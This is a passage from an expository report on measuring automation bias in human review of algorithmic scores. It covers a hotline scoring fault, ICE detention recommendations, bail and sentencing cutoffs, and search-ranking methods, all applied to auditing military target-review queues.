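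Workers screened in 66 percent of the reports that carried the flag, but only 57 percent of those that carried it by mistake. They seemed better at spotting scores that were too low. Among reports with a displayed score of 11 to 15, they screened in almost 60 percent of those whose correct score was higher and around 30 percent of the rest. After the home visits, the county opened a case for more than half of the families whose displayed scores were too low, compared with 15 percent of the others, so the extra investigations look justified.

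Besides seeing the score, the workers had heard the call and could open the county's records, where the family's history was intact. Many had done the job before the software existed. The workers saw no explanation of the score, and De-Arteaga and colleagues think one could have helped by exposing the zeros or hurt by persuading workers that they didn't need to check the records themselves.

### Same flag, or same correct score?

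The 66 and 57 percent figures come from comparing reports that looked the same on screen but had different correct scores. The gap between them suggests that workers used information besides the flag. Measuring rank dependence requires comparing reports that had the same correct score but looked different on screen.

The same researchers, Fogliato, De-Arteaga and Chouldechova, made that comparison in a longer paper with almost the same title, *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*. Its counts for 10,946 reports add up as follows.

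| | Flag shown | Flag not shown |
|---|---|---|
| Should have had a flag | 891 | 1,958 |
| Should not have had a flag | 41 | 8,056 |

The fault mostly removed flags. About 69 percent of the reports that should have been flagged were not, yet workers screened in about the same share of these as of the correctly flagged reports. At face value, the flag made no difference to whether workers screened in these high-risk families, though workers still saw fairly high scores for most of them.

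The evidence on mistaken flags is less comforting. Workers screened in the only 41 reports flagged by mistake more often than other reports that deserved no flag. With other factors held equal, the odds were about 2.4 times as high, and the investigations that followed were less likely to lead to a case. The difference in odds had a p-value of 0.02, which missed the researchers' threshold of 0.01, so they call it only a hint of automation bias. Chance could also explain the first paper's 9-point gap, because a rate of 57 percent among 41 reports has a margin of error of about 15 points.

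A bigger difficulty is that the fault wasn't random. A lookup that wrongly returns zero doesn't change the score of a family with no history, so the errors must have fallen mainly on families that had one. Fogliato and colleagues could partly predict the size of the error from other facts about the report. They also found that, among screened-in reports with the same correct score, the odds of leading to a case were about 2.8 times as high for those that had been scored too low. If these families were at greater risk than their correct scores implied, workers could have given some weight to the low scores and still screened in as many of them. Merit would then hide the score's effect on workers' decisions, as it did for the urgent targets in the first section.

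The recalculated scores may also reflect information added after the worker's decision, because the county's records change as a case develops, for example when someone else turns out to be the suspected abuser. An investigation could therefore have raised the recalculated score of a report that a worker had screened in, making the worker look more perceptive than they were. De-Arteaga and colleagues expect such changes to matter much less than the zeros.

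The study is good evidence that workers didn't follow the scores blindly, but we can't tell from it precisely how much the scores swayed them. The scores did have some influence. In the first paper, the share of reports deserving a flag that workers screened in rose from 58 percent before the software arrived to 71 percent afterwards. The overall screen-in rate stayed at about 45 percent, so the county was investigating a different set of families.

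### A detention tool that stopped recommending release

US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) has used software since 2013 that recommends whether to detain people while the agency tries to deport them. The software rates each person's flight risk and danger to the public as low, medium or high, and bases its recommendation on these ratings. An officer either agrees or gives reasons for disagreeing, and a supervisor makes the final decision.

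On 5 June 2017, ICE removed release from the software's possible recommendations, leaving only detention or referral to a supervisor. It also changed the software to refer two-thirds fewer cases. From then on, the software recommended detention in more than 90% of cases.

Hausman (2025), in *Risk Assessment as Policy in Immigration Detention Decisions*, compared decisions made shortly before and after that date, a method called *regression discontinuity in time*. People whom ICE processed in early June should have been much like those it processed a little later, so a sudden change in decisions would suggest that the software caused it, provided nothing else changed at the same time. Releases, including releases on bond, fell from around 10 percent of decisions to around 5 percent.

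Officers became only slightly more likely to override the software. If they had relied only on their own assessments, releases should have stayed near 10 percent, which would have required them to override many more detention recommendations. When officers did choose release, supervisors became more likely to overrule them.

The 5-point fall is an average over all decisions, including those for people whom the software would have recommended detaining anyway, so the effect on people whose recommendation changed must have been larger. The update altered the flight-risk scores as well as the recommendations, and Hausman couldn't separate the effects of the two changes.

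### Who was following whom?

Before the update, officers overrode well over half of the software's release recommendations and almost none of its detention recommendations. The update therefore brought the software's recommendations closer to the decisions officers were already making, so few overrides afterwards could mean that officers agreed with the recommendations.

ICE's New York records help test this. In *Declaration of David Hausman*, a statement for a lawsuit, Hausman (2020) counted the people whom the software rated low on both flight risk and danger. Subtracting the yearly counts from the totals before and after the change gives these figures.

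| Period | People rated low on both | Software recommended release | ICE released |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 113 | 82 (73%) | 47 (42%) |
| 1 January to 5 June 2017 | 155 | 148 (95%) | 31 (20%) |
| 6 June to 31 December 2017 | 89 | 0 | 2 (2%) |
| 2018 | 163 | 0 | 5 (3%) |

The release rate had already halved before the software changed, even though the software was recommending release for nearly everyone in this group. Donald Trump had become president in January 2017, and new instructions in February required officers to treat all immigration violations alike. Koulish and Evans (2020), in *Injustice and the Disappearance of Discretionary Detention under Trump*, found that overrides for people who posed little danger to the public rose from about 15 percent in February to almost 40 percent in May, then dropped in June. They argue that these disagreements helped bring about the new version,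 which would mean that overrides fell in June because the software's recommendations had changed to match the officers' decisions.

The 2018 figures are even harder to attribute to deference. The software recommended detention for only 19 of the 163 low-risk people and referred the other 144 to a supervisor without a recommendation. ICE detained 158 of the 163 without bond, including at least 139 for whom the software had made no recommendation.

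The software probably still had some effect of its own. Hausman's national study found a sudden drop at the date of the change, which a gradual hardening of attitudes wouldn't produce. The New York table can't confirm this, because it covers months at a time and the drop after 5 June could be the spring's decline continuing.

Override rates can also change even when the software stays the same. Koulish and Calvo (2019), in *The Human Factor*, examined 1.4 million ICE cases from 2012 to 2016 and found that officers' disagreement rate rose from about 4 percent to almost 14 percent as the 2016 election approached, though the algorithm had not changed. An auditor who saw only the override rate might have concluded that the software had got worse.

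### Why the two results differ

The hotline workers could find out that a score was wrong because the family's records contradicted it. The ICE officers had no comparable error to find, because the new recommendations followed from a policy. Nothing in a detainee's file could prove them mistaken, although the low risk ratings might have made an officer hesitate. The county could test how much independent information mattered by checking whether workers trained before it introduced the software corrected more errors than later recruits. Its data identify the worker on each report, but neither paper makes this comparison.

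Supervisor approval could also explain some of the difference. Both agencies made it harder to disagree with certain recommendations, and Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, suggests that recommendations influence bail judges by changing the consequences judges face for certain decisions. Hotline workers still screened out a third of flagged reports, so the need for approval didn't always stop them. The 41 mistaken flags are the best test of its effect, but an auditor can't tell from them whether a worker believed the flag or didn't want to ask a supervisor. To find out, an agency would have to show some flags without requiring approval. ICE's records list the officer's decision separately from the supervisor's. An auditor with only the final decisions would have missed that supervisors were overruling some of the officers who disagreed with the software.

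Institutional pressure is the best-supported explanation, at least in New York, where detention of low-risk people rose before the software changed and continued when it gave no recommendation. Hausman also suggests that ICE officers' lack of independence could explain why they almost never overrode a recommendation to detain. A military target reviewer probably works within a chain of command, as an ICE officer does, but may have access to the underlying evidence, as a hotline worker does, so it would be rash to assume that either result applies to military review.

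### When disagreement makes decisions worse

So far, overrides have looked like a sign of careful review. *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2025) tests whether they improve decisions, using bail judges in a large mid-Atlantic city. By law, judges there must consider only whether a defendant is likely to miss court or be arrested again before trial, so researchers can measure their decisions against that standard.

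A judge who releases more people will usually see more misconduct, so the study compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate. If a judge released 70 percent of defendants, the study compared that group with the 70 percent the algorithm rated safest. The judge had detained some of the people in the algorithm's group, so nobody knows how they would have behaved if released. But the court assigned cases to judges more or less at random, and more lenient judges had released similar defendants. The researchers used misconduct rates across lenient and strict judges to estimate the rate if everyone in the algorithm's group had gone free.

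They found that 90 percent of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it, while the other 10 percent did better. In the 2023 working paper, nearly 70 percent would have done better by choosing their overrides with a coin toss. On average, the judges' discretion raised misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15 percent.

The better and worse judges overrode the algorithm at similar rates and for similar-looking defendants, so an auditor couldn't have told them apart by counting overrides. They differed in how they used information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the worse judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The worse judges were also more likely to detain low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested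 for a serious violent offense while on release.

These results depend on the estimates for people the judges detained, though Angelova and colleagues got similar answers with several methods. Grading target reviewers this way would be much harder, because rejected nominations rarely have a later outcome to check. An organization could still assign nominations to reviewers at random, which would at least show whether some reviewers' approvals prove mistaken more often than others'.

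### What to keep for the next fault

The hotline study was possible because the county had stored the *score shown* to workers. However, the county couldn't reproduce the fault, so nobody can work out which wrong scores the software would have given to reports from before August 2016. Those scores would have made it possible to check whether workers were already screening in the same kinds of families at higher rates before they could see a score. If they were, the difference couldn't have come from the score.

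An organization also needs the *score that should have been shown*. To calculate it without hindsight, the organization needs a copy of the inputs as they stood at the time of the decision. After a deliberate change to the software, it needs the advice the previous version would have given, so it should keep old versions working and run them on new cases. If ICE had done this, it could have identified exactly which people lost a release recommendation in June 2017.

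The third essential is the *date of every software change*. For the New York declaration, Hausman inferred the date from the last day on which the software recommended release, and had to treat as errors three stray release recommendations from one day in 2019. This method works when a whole category of advice disappears, but a small change to the weight of one factor would leave no such trace, and ICE used 19 versions of the algorithm between 2012 and 2016. ICE's database records the version used for each case, which is a good model.

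Official descriptions are a poor substitute for these records. After the 2017 change, an ICE spokesman told Vice that the software could still make recommendations about bond (*ICE Modified Its Risk Assessment Software So It Automatically Recommends Detention*). But the New York data contain no recommendation to set bond in the 11,185 cases after 13 February 2015.

An organization with all three records could use a fault in a target queue to estimate how much rank affects approval. Suppose the ranking software fails to read satellite images for two days, and nominations that depend on them fall down the list. Reviewers can still open the images. They approve 70 percent of these nominations during the fault, down from 80 percent the week before, while the approval rate for other nominations falls from 85 to 84 percent. If both rates would otherwise have changed by the same amount, the fall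 in rank lowered approvals by about 9 percentage points. If the images had also disappeared from the reviewers' files, the comparison could not isolate the effect of rank, because reviewers would have had a good reason to reject more of those nominations.

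## Bail recommendations and search advertisements: comparing cases at a cutoff

ICE's software change in June 2017 let Hausman compare people before and after it. A tier cutoff in a target queue allows a similar comparison in every batch. Suppose the software labels each nomination with a score of 70 or more "Tier A" and the rest "Tier B". A nomination at 70 should have hardly more merit than one at 69, but only the first gets the better label. If approvals rise sharply between the two scores, the label is the most likely reason. This comparison is called a *regression discontinuity*. It needs only a log of scores, tiers and decisions, not a shuffled queue or a software fault.

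### How to measure the jump

The score, which determines the tier, is the *running variable*, and 70 is the *cutoff*. An analyst plots the approval rate against the score and fits one line to the nominations below 70 and another to those at 70 and above.

Suppose the approval rate rises by half a percentage point with each point of score, reaching 71 percent at a score of 69, and is 84 percent at the cutoff of 70. Continuing the trend from below the cutoff gives a predicted rate of 71.5 percent at 70, so the jump is 84 − 71.5 = 12.5 percentage points. The remaining half point of the 13-point difference is the ordinary rise in approval with score.

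The lines matter more when the comparison includes scores further from the cutoff. The table shows how the same reviewers' approvals would look if every score had the same number of nominations.

| Comparison | Tier B approved | Tier A approved | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scores 40–69 and 70–99 | 63.75% | 91.25% | 27.5 |
| Scores 65–69 and 70–74 | 70% | 85% | 15 |
| Scores 69 and 70 | 71% | 84% | 13 |
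| Both lines at 70 | 71.5% | 84% | 12.5 |

An auditor who compared the two tiers as a whole would estimate the label's effect at more than twice its actual size, because Tier A nominations are better on average.

Comparing only scores of 69 and 70 would avoid most of that error, but few nominations have exactly those scores. With 50 nominations at each score, the 13-point gap would have a margin of error of about 16 points. The analyst therefore uses a wider range of scores, called the *bandwidth*, and relies on the fitted lines to remove the difference in merit. If the bandwidth is too wide, approval may follow a smooth curve across it, and two straight lines fitted to a curve can show a jump that isn't there. Analysts usually repeat the calculation with several bandwidths and distrust a jump that appears with only one of them.

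In one equation, with T equal to 1 for Tier A and 0 for Tier B, the approval rate is

a + b(score − 70) + J·T + c(score − 70)·T

Here a is the lower line's value at the cutoff, b is its slope, c is the change in slope above the cutoff, and J is the jump. In the example, a is 71.5, b is 0.5, c is zero, and J is 12.5.

Comparing cases just above and just below the cutoff controls for merit, because the difference in merit between the two groups shrinks to zero as their scores approach the cutoff. This holds only if merit doesn't also jump there, and two checks can detect such a jump.

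A check for *bunching* counts the nominations at each score. Unusually many at 70 and 71, with unusually few at 68 and 69, suggest that someone has been raising scores to reach the cutoff. A check for *balance* repeats the analysis with a recorded feature, such as the number of independent sources, in place of approval. The feature may rise with the score but shouldn't jump at 70. Neither check can rule out a jump in an unrecorded feature.

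### Kentucky's bail recommendations

Between March 2011 and June 2013, Kentucky used a checklist to predict whether a defendant would miss court or be arrested again before trial. Totals of 0 to 5 points meant low risk, 6 to 13 moderate and 14 to 24 high. A court officer phoned a judge and described the case. The officer could mention the risk level but not the points. The judge decided within a few minutes whether to require money for the defendant's release.

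A state law that took effect on 8 June 2011 recommended release without money bail for all defendants at low or moderate risk and made no recommendation for those at high risk. A judge could override the recommendation by giving a reason, even one as short as "flight risk". About 90 percent of cases were low or moderate risk, but judges had been granting release without money bail in only 32 percent of cases, so following the recommendation would have meant a large change.

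Albright studied about 131,000 bail decisions from this period. After the law, defendants just below the 14-point cutoff were 12.7 percentage points more likely to get release without money bail than those just above it. Only 16 percent of defendants at 14 points got this kind of release.

The recommendation may not account for all 12.7 points, because the risk label also changes from moderate to high at a score of 14, and a judge might respond to the word "high" even without a recommendation. The defendants also differ across the cutoff. In the balance check, the share with a prior felony conviction rises from around 40 percent just below it to around 60 percent just above. This can happen with a whole-number score because neighboring totals come from different combinations of answers. In the checklist that McKay (2025) reproduces in *Who decides?*, a pending case adds 7 points and a prior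 felony conviction adds only 1.

Both differences already existed before the law, when nobody made recommendations. Albright therefore measured the jump in the earlier cases and subtracted it, a method called *difference in discontinuities*. The cutoff between low and moderate risk is a useful comparison because the label changes there but the recommendation doesn't.

| Cutoff | Jump before the law | Jump after the law | Difference in points |
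|---|---|---|---|
| Low to moderate risk | 7.9 | 9.9 | 2.0 |
| Moderate to high risk | 6.5 | 12.7 | 6.2 |

About half of the jump at the upper cutoff predated the recommendation. The remaining 6.2 percentage points are an increase of about 40 percent over the base of 16 percent.

The law also required officers to tell judges the risk level, which had previously been optional. Some of the 6.2 points could therefore come from judges hearing the label for the first time. At the lower cutoff, the jump before the law was 80 percent as large as the jump after it (7.9 / 9.9), so Albright infers that judges had been using the labels in about 80 percent of cases. If the entire 6.5-point jump before the law came from the label, the label's full effect would be 6.5 / 0.8 = 8.1 points, and extending it to the other fifth of cases would add at most 1.6 points. That leaves 4.6 to 6.2 points for the recommendation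 itself, a rise of roughly 30 to 40 percent.

Albright's estimate of the increase for cases near the cutoff fell from 50 percent in a March 2024 draft to 40 percent in the November draft. The newest version uses 50 percent only for the average rise across all low- and moderate-risk cases, before adjusting for the labels. The earlier jump is also less certain because it rests on less than three months of cases.

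Even the lower figure is surprising if a recommendation only gives judges information, because judges who already knew that a defendant was at moderate risk learned nothing about that defendant from it. Albright thinks judges were influenced because following the legislature's advice let them share the blame with the legislature if the defendant committed a crime. The results fit that explanation but don't test it directly, and the judges may instead have respected the legislature's wishes.

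A tier label could work the same way. Reviewers who have read the score might still approve more readily if "Tier A" means that headquarters wants the target approved. Explaining how the score works wouldn't remove that pressure.

### A second cutoff, in Virginia

Virginia used a risk score to keep some people convicted of drug, theft or fraud offenses out of jail or prison. From July 2002, a checkbox on the front of the sentencing worksheet recommended an alternative punishment for defendants who scored below a cutoff. The score was on a later page.

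Stevenson and Doleac (2019), in *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, found that defendants just above the cutoff were 6 percentage points more likely to go to jail or prison than those just below it, and that their sentences were about 23 percent longer. In the *Online Appendix* to the journal version, Stevenson and Doleac (2023) reported that sentences were 1.75 months longer above the cutoff, compared with an average of 10.7 months. Even with 9,404 cases, the 95 percent interval for that difference ran from about five days to more than three months. The Virginia results are therefore decent evidence that the recommendation mattered, though they give a poor estimate of the size of its effect.

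In the Virginia study, a prosecutor or probation officer filled in the worksheet and could have altered an answer to put a defendant on the preferred side of the cutoff. Scores showed no obvious bunching there, but bunching was hard to detect because multiples of three were especially common. To test for altered scores, Stevenson and Doleac relied mainly on balance checks, and found no jump at the cutoff in defendants' age, sex, race, offense, recent convictions or the sentence that the ordinary guidelines recommended.

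Missing scores are harder to rule out. Only about 70 percent of the defendants who appeared eligible had a completed assessment, partly because the researchers' definition of eligibility was too broad. Officials told them that prosecutors who had already agreed on a sentence were less likely to complete the assessment. If prosecutors skipped it more often when they expected a low score, the defendants just below the cutoff would be unusual. The balance checks make this less likely, but an auditor should still count nominations that never received a score.

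Judges followed the recommendation for an alternative punishment in only 44 percent of cases. There can still be a jump at the cutoff, because a recommendation can change a few decisions even if judges usually reject it.

People who got no recommendation fared differently in the two states. In Kentucky, high-risk defendants were released without money bail about as often after the law as before, so the recommendation helped those who got it without visibly harming those who didn't. In Virginia, introducing the score didn't change the overall incarceration rate for eligible defendants. Stevenson and Doleac infer that judges became more lenient with people who had the recommendation and harsher with people who didn't.

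Regression discontinuity measures only the gap between the two sides of a cutoff. A 12.5-point jump in the approval rate at the edge of Tier A could therefore mean that the label causes reviewers to approve targets they would otherwise reject, or that reviewers now reject Tier B targets they would once have approved. The first would put more people at risk. An organization would need approval records from before it introduced the tiers to find out which had happened.

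### Advertisements that narrowly won

Bail and sentencing each have one or two cutoffs, but a ranked list has one between every pair of adjacent items. In *Position Effects in Search Advertising and their Moderators*, Narayanan and Kalyanam (2015) used such cutoffs between search advertisements to measure how much a higher position on Google increased clicks.

Google ranked the advertisements for each search phrase by AdRank, which multiplied the advertiser's bid by a quality measure based mainly on how many clicks Google expected. The advertisements at the top would therefore have drawn more clicks than those below them even if shown in the same position. Advertisers' choices added to this difference. A shop that specializes in tennis shoes will probably get more clicks on its advertisements for tennis shoes than on those for cycling shoes, and may also bid more for the tennis advertisements.

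Narayanan and Kalyanam used the gap between neighbors' AdRanks as the running variable, with a cutoff at zero. Suppose one shop bids 50 cents with a quality score of 6, and its neighbor bids 42 cents with a score of 7. Their AdRanks, in dollars, are 3.00 and 2.94. The first shop's gap is 0.06 and the second's is −0.06, so the first gets the higher place. A slightly different bid could reverse them. A jump in clicks between advertisements that barely lost and those that barely won is the effect of moving up one place.

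The researchers describe the method further in a patent application, *Method and System for Measuring the Effectiveness of Search Advertising* (Kalyanam and Narayanan, 2013). They suggest starting with a bandwidth of about 5 percent of the gap's standard deviation, then checking whether other bandwidths change the answer. They also compared each advertiser only with itself, for the same search phrase and day of the week, so that popular products didn't distort the results.

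Advertisers could not easily aim for a narrow win, because they never saw their competitors' bids or quality scores. Researchers usually can't see them either, but Narayanan and Kalyanam had data from four retailers that had competed until one bought the other three. The four kept advertising separately for a time after that. In 330,336 of the 23.7 million daily records, two of these retailers held adjacent positions and all the necessary scores were available.

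The effects were much smaller than a simple comparison of average clicks suggested, and some positions had no effect. Zimmerman (2015) gives the figures in *Sridhar Narayanan*, an article for Stanford's business school.

| Move up one place | Increase in clicks |
|---|---|
| Second to first | about 20% |
| Third to second | none |
| Fourth to third | 10.7% |
| Sixth to fifth | 16.7% |
| Seventh to sixth | 19.5% |
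| Eighth to seventh | none |

The layout of the page may explain part of this uneven pattern. The third place in the right-hand column was beside the first ordinary search result, where people tended to look. The fifth was the first that people had to scroll to see. An auditor who estimated a single average effect of moving up one rank would miss such differences. In a target queue, the places to test first are the bottom of the opening screen and any line drawn between tiers.

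Narayanan told Zimmerman that the true effects were sometimes only a third or a fourth of what correlations suggested. In the 2013 patent application, however, he and Kalyanam reported that correlations understated the effects, apparently using data from the same four retailers. Both accounts describe little difference between second and third place. The uneven pattern across positions therefore seems more reliable than any general rule about how much a simple comparison misstates the effects.

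Position mattered more for smaller advertisers and for consumers with little experience of the advertiser under that search phrase, and less when the phrase named a brand or product. Goldman and Rao (2015), in *Experiments as Instruments*, used a search engine's own experiments and also found larger effects for less-known sites on generic searches. If reviewers behave similarly, rank should matter most for targets they haven't seen before. An auditor could check this by comparing the effect of rank on new nominations with its effect on sites from a long-standing list.

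Near-ties provide less evidence to an auditor of a target queue than they did to the retailers. Retailers advertise the same product day after day, but most nominations go through the queue once, so the auditor would have to compare many narrow winners with many narrow losers. Moving from rank 88 to rank 87 also probably changes very little. Researchers at LinkedIn instead used past changes to their ranking system, which can move items much further.

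### When the cutoff moves

The example so far has used a fixed cutoff of 70. A military with enough reviewers for 30 urgent cases a day might instead put the top 30 nominations in Tier A, whatever their scores. The cutoff could then be 80 on a busy day and 60 on a quiet one.

A nomination with a score of 70 would be in Tier B on the busy day and Tier A on the quiet day. Suppose the Tier A label raises the chance of approval by 12.5 percentage points, and reviewers are 10 points less likely to approve a nomination when they are busy. An auditor who compared nominations with the same score across the two days would find a gap of 22.5 points and attribute all of it to the label.

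The auditor can fix this by measuring each score from its own batch's cutoff. A nomination at 81 on the busy day and one at 61 on the quiet day are then both one point above the cutoff. The auditor compares each with nominations just below the cutoff in the same batch, where the reviewers were equally strict. The result averages over cutoffs at quite different scores, so the log must contain the cutoff for every batch.

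The problem is harder when past decisions change later scores. If the software learns from approvals, and reviewers approve more nominations because they are in Tier A, the software will give similar nominations higher scores in the future. Those scores would then partly reflect the reviewers' earlier reliance on the label.

Odeh-Couvertier, Zayas-Cabán and colleagues (2025) address this kind of feedback in *Designing a quasi-experiment to study the clinical impact of adaptive risk prediction*. They consider a clinic that refers patients to a program when their predicted risk exceeds a threshold, while both the prediction model and the threshold change over time. For each patient, they calculate *counterfactual risks*, the scores the patient would have had under the models and thresholds in use at other times. They then compare patients whose whole sets of scores are similar, instead of relying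 on the one score each patient received.

The method was tested on simulated patients. In one test, the program had room for 30 percent of them. Among the first 400 patients, the clinic referred those whose predicted ten-year risk of heart disease or stroke was above 10 percent. It then adjusted the threshold after every 100 patients, and the threshold settled at around 18 percent. Near that final threshold, the true effect of a referral was to raise the chance of attending a preventive visit by 24.7 percentage points. The method estimated 24.0 points, with an interval from 19.3 to 28.8.

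The result is encouraging, but the simulation was built to satisfy the method's assumptions. One assumption is that a patient's outcome depends only on that patient's own referral. Target approvals would violate this if nominations competed for a limited number of strikes. The method also requires the organization to rerun old versions of the software on new cases, which the hotline and ICE studies would have needed too.

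### When analysts adjust the score

Analysts who know the cutoff may raise a nomination's score from 69 to 70 because they believe in the nomination. Even if they are right, the adjustment can look exactly like rank dependence.

In a hypothetical example, 100 nominations score 69, another 100 score 70, and reviewers ignore the tier. At 69, 20 nominations have strong evidence and a 95 percent chance of approval, while the other 80 have a 65 percent chance, for an average of 71 percent. The average at 70 is 71.5 percent. The analysts then raise the scores of the 20 strong nominations by one point. Approval falls to 65 percent at 69 and rises to 75 percent at 70, a 10-point gap that the label did not cause. The bunching check would help here because there are now 80 nominations at 69 and 120 at 70.

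The better protection is to log the machine's original score and use it as the running variable. The label then changes at the cutoff for only some nominations. If analysts moved a fifth of the nominations just below 70 into Tier A, the share in Tier A jumps from 20 to 100 percent at the cutoff. The auditor divides the jump in the approval rate by the jump in that share. An 8-percentage-point jump in the approval rate would mean the label adds 8 / 0.8 = 10 percentage points for the nominations whose tier depended on the machine's score. Statisticians call this a *fuzzy* regression discontinuity.

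A tier for the top 30 nominations in each batch is harder to aim for than a fixed cutoff because analysts, like Google's advertisers, wouldn't know exactly what score they had to beat. They could still raise a favored nomination by 20 points to be safe, and such a large adjustment would leave no bunching at the cutoff.

### Ranks are too coarse

If the top 30 nominations form Tier A, using rank as the running variable and comparing ranks 30 and 31 can be misleading, because the gap in merit between neighboring ranks can vary widely. The two nominations might be nearly tied in one batch, with scores of 75.2 and 75.1, but far apart in another, with scores of 82 and 71.

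The bunching check also doesn't work on ranks, because every batch has exactly one nomination at rank 30 and one at rank 31, however much the analysts have adjusted the scores. The auditor needs the scores themselves, preferably with decimals, even if reviewers see only ranks.

Whole-number scores fall in between. In Kentucky, nobody could have a score between 13 and 14, so the analysis depended on how approval would have changed over that last point. The uneven felony records suggest that a point could matter a lot. With a score from 1 to 100 the steps are smaller, but the same problem arises if the software calculates the score by adding a few large whole numbers.

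### When Tier A means more than a label

Tiers are meant to change how people work, so an organization might send Tier A to its most experienced reviewers, allow them ten minutes instead of three, or show the two tiers on separate screens. Any of these differences would start at a score of 70, where the label also changes. The 12.5-point jump would still be the effect of being placed in Tier A, but the auditor couldn't tell which change had caused it.

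The remedy would depend on the cause. If approvals jump because reviewers trust the label, hiding it might help. If they jump because Tier B reviewers don't have time to confirm good targets, so they reject them to be safe, hiding the label would not help.

Records from before and after a change can separate the causes if the organization changes one thing at a time. Suppose the same reviewers once handled both tiers with the same time limit, and the jump was 8 points. The organization then gave Tier A more time, and the jump grew to 12.5 points. The extra time probably accounts for the additional 4.5 points, if the effect of the label stayed the same. Albright used this calculation for the bail recommendation. If the organization had introduced the tiers, the new reviewers and the time limits on the same day, a comparison with the earlier records would give only their combined effect.

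A second cutoff can also help, as it did in Kentucky. If there is a Tier C, and the same people review B and C under the same rules, the jump in approvals between those two tiers comes from the label alone. An auditor would be guessing that the step from C to B influences reviewers as much as the step from B to A, because reviewers may give more weight to "top tier" than to "middle tier". To collect new data, the organization could randomly assign nominations with scores from 65 to 74 to reviewers, regardless of tier, and allow the same time for each review.

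### Far from the cutoff

The standard objection to regression discontinuity is that its result applies only near the cutoff. A 12.5-point jump at 70 doesn't show how the label affects a nomination at 95, which might win approval anyway, or how it would affect one at 40.

Kentucky and Virginia both have evidence on cases further from the cutoff, but it comes from other methods. Albright compared how decisions changed after the law at every score from 0 to 13, using high-risk cases as the benchmark. Release without money bail rose by 10 to 20 percentage points at every score. It rose by about 15 points even among people charged with misdemeanors who scored zero, whom any judge would have recognized as low risk. At a score of 13, this method gives an increase of 10.1 points, compared with 6.2 from the difference in discontinuities, so the size of the estimate depends on the method.

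In Virginia, Stevenson and Doleac predicted scores for defendants sentenced before the system existed. After the system began, sentences grew by about 10 percent for the fifth of defendants with the highest predicted risk and fell by about 7 percent for the fifth with the lowest. In both states, then, the score's influence extended beyond cases near the cutoff. Both findings required records from before the recommendations began, which a military that has always used tiers wouldn't have.

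The limitation is serious for targets because the worst errors may be far from the cutoff. If the software mistakes a hospital for a headquarters and gives it a score of 98, reviewers may trust that score. Comparing nominations scored 69 and 70 doesn't measure how much reviewers rely on a score that high.

Comparing cases at a cutoff can also miss reliance on the score altogether. A reviewer who, like Reviewer C in the first section, goes only by the score might approve 69 percent of nominations scored 69, 70 percent of those scored 70, and so on up the scale. This reviewer depends completely on the machine, but the approval rate has no jump at the cutoff.

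## Search and feed logs: using past changes of the ranking system

A new version of ranking software can move a nomination from the bottom of the queue to the top, a much larger move than a near-tie at a cutoff produces. Past software changes can therefore reveal reliance on the machine's ranking that a comparison at a cutoff would miss. Search engines and social networks change their rankings often, and their researchers have developed ways to learn from old logs instead of running new experiments.

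New experiments that change the order of results can make search worse for users. In *Position Bias Estimation for Unbiased Learning to Rank in Personal Search*, Wang, Golbandi and colleagues (2018) tested random ordering in Google's email and file-storage search. They scored each service by how near the top of the page people clicked. Shuffling the top results lowered that score by 14 percent for email and 31 percent for files. Swapping only the first two results lowered it by 7 percent for email and 12 percent for files.

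### Items that could have been in either place

*Estimating Position Bias without Intrusive Interventions* (Agarwal, Zaitsev and colleagues, 2019) introduced an alternative called *intervention harvesting*. It needs logs from at least two *rankers*, meaning versions of the ranking software. For every search in the log, the analyst works out where each ranker would have put each result. If one ranker puts a page third and another puts it eighth, the page could have appeared in either place. The analyst collects all such pages and compares the click rates of those that appeared third and those that appeared eighth.

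The two groups should be equally relevant on average, as long as the choice of ranker did not depend on the search. The method doesn't require any search to occur twice, so it can also work for nominations.

Rankers seldom handle equal shares of the work, and this can distort the comparison. Suppose a military has used two versions of its targeting software, and the old version ranked three-quarters of the batches. An auditor runs both versions on every batch and finds 800 nominations that the two versions place in different halves of the queue. The old version puts 400 of these (group X) in the top half, and the new version puts the other 400 (group Y) there.

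| | Approved when in the top half | Approved when in the bottom half |
|---|---|---|
| Group X (old version ranks it high) | 270 of 300 (90%) | 80 of 100 (80%) |
| Group Y (new version ranks it high) | 70 of 100 (70%) | 180 of 300 (60%) |
| Both groups, simple total | 340 of 400 (85%) | 260 of 400 (65%) |
| Both groups, weighted | 80% | 70% |

Being in the top half adds 10 percentage points in each group, but the simple totals show a gap of 20. The old version ranked most of the batches, so most of the nominations that reviewers saw in the top half came from group X, which had better evidence.

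To deal with this, Agarwal and colleagues weight each response by the inverse of the share of the work in which the item would have had that place. In the example, the weight is 4/3 for places that the old version assigned and 4 for places that the new version assigned. Groups X and Y then count equally in both columns, and the gap is the correct 10 points. For clicks, the analyst divides one weighted rate by the other to get a ratio of position propensities, but for approvals the analyst subtracts one rate from the other to get rank dependence directly.

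### How the rankers got their cases

The whole method depends on one condition:

P(ranker | search) = P(ranker)

Knowing what someone searched for must not help anyone guess which ranker answered. An *A/B test* meets this condition by design, because the company randomly assigns users or searches to different versions of the ranker. *Intervention Harvesting for Context-Dependent Examination-Bias Estimation* (Fang, Agarwal and Joachims, 2019) points out that an ordinary update can also meet it, if the searches and the people making them stay much the same before and after.

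That assumption would be risky in a war, because the old software might have ranked mostly fixed sites in the first week, and the new software mostly moving targets in the fifth.

Groups X and Y are the same size, because each nomination that an update lifts into the top half pushes another one out. A general change in strictness can therefore cancel out in the average. If reviewers became 5 points stricter about everything on the day of the update, the gap in the example would grow to 15 points in group X and shrink to 5 in group Y, and the average would still be 10.

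The errors don't cancel if reviewers change their standards for only one kind of target. If they became 10 points stricter about moving targets alone, and group Y consisted of moving targets, the gap in group Y would disappear and the estimate would fall to 5 points. This is quite likely in practice, because the same new guidance could lead engineers to change the ranking and reviewers to change their standards.

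### Tests on arXiv and Google Drive

Agarwal and colleagues checked the method against real swaps on the arXiv search engine. They assigned about half of the searches to an experiment that swapped the first result with one further down. The rest got an unaltered page from one of three rankers, chosen at random. The test ran for eleven weeks and covered about 53,000 searches and 25,600 clicks. The harvested estimates mostly fell inside the 95 percent confidence interval from the swaps, and their interval was narrower.

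The three rankers were about equally good, but all three gave the same rank to only 7 percent of the documents. The other 93 percent could therefore contribute to the estimate.

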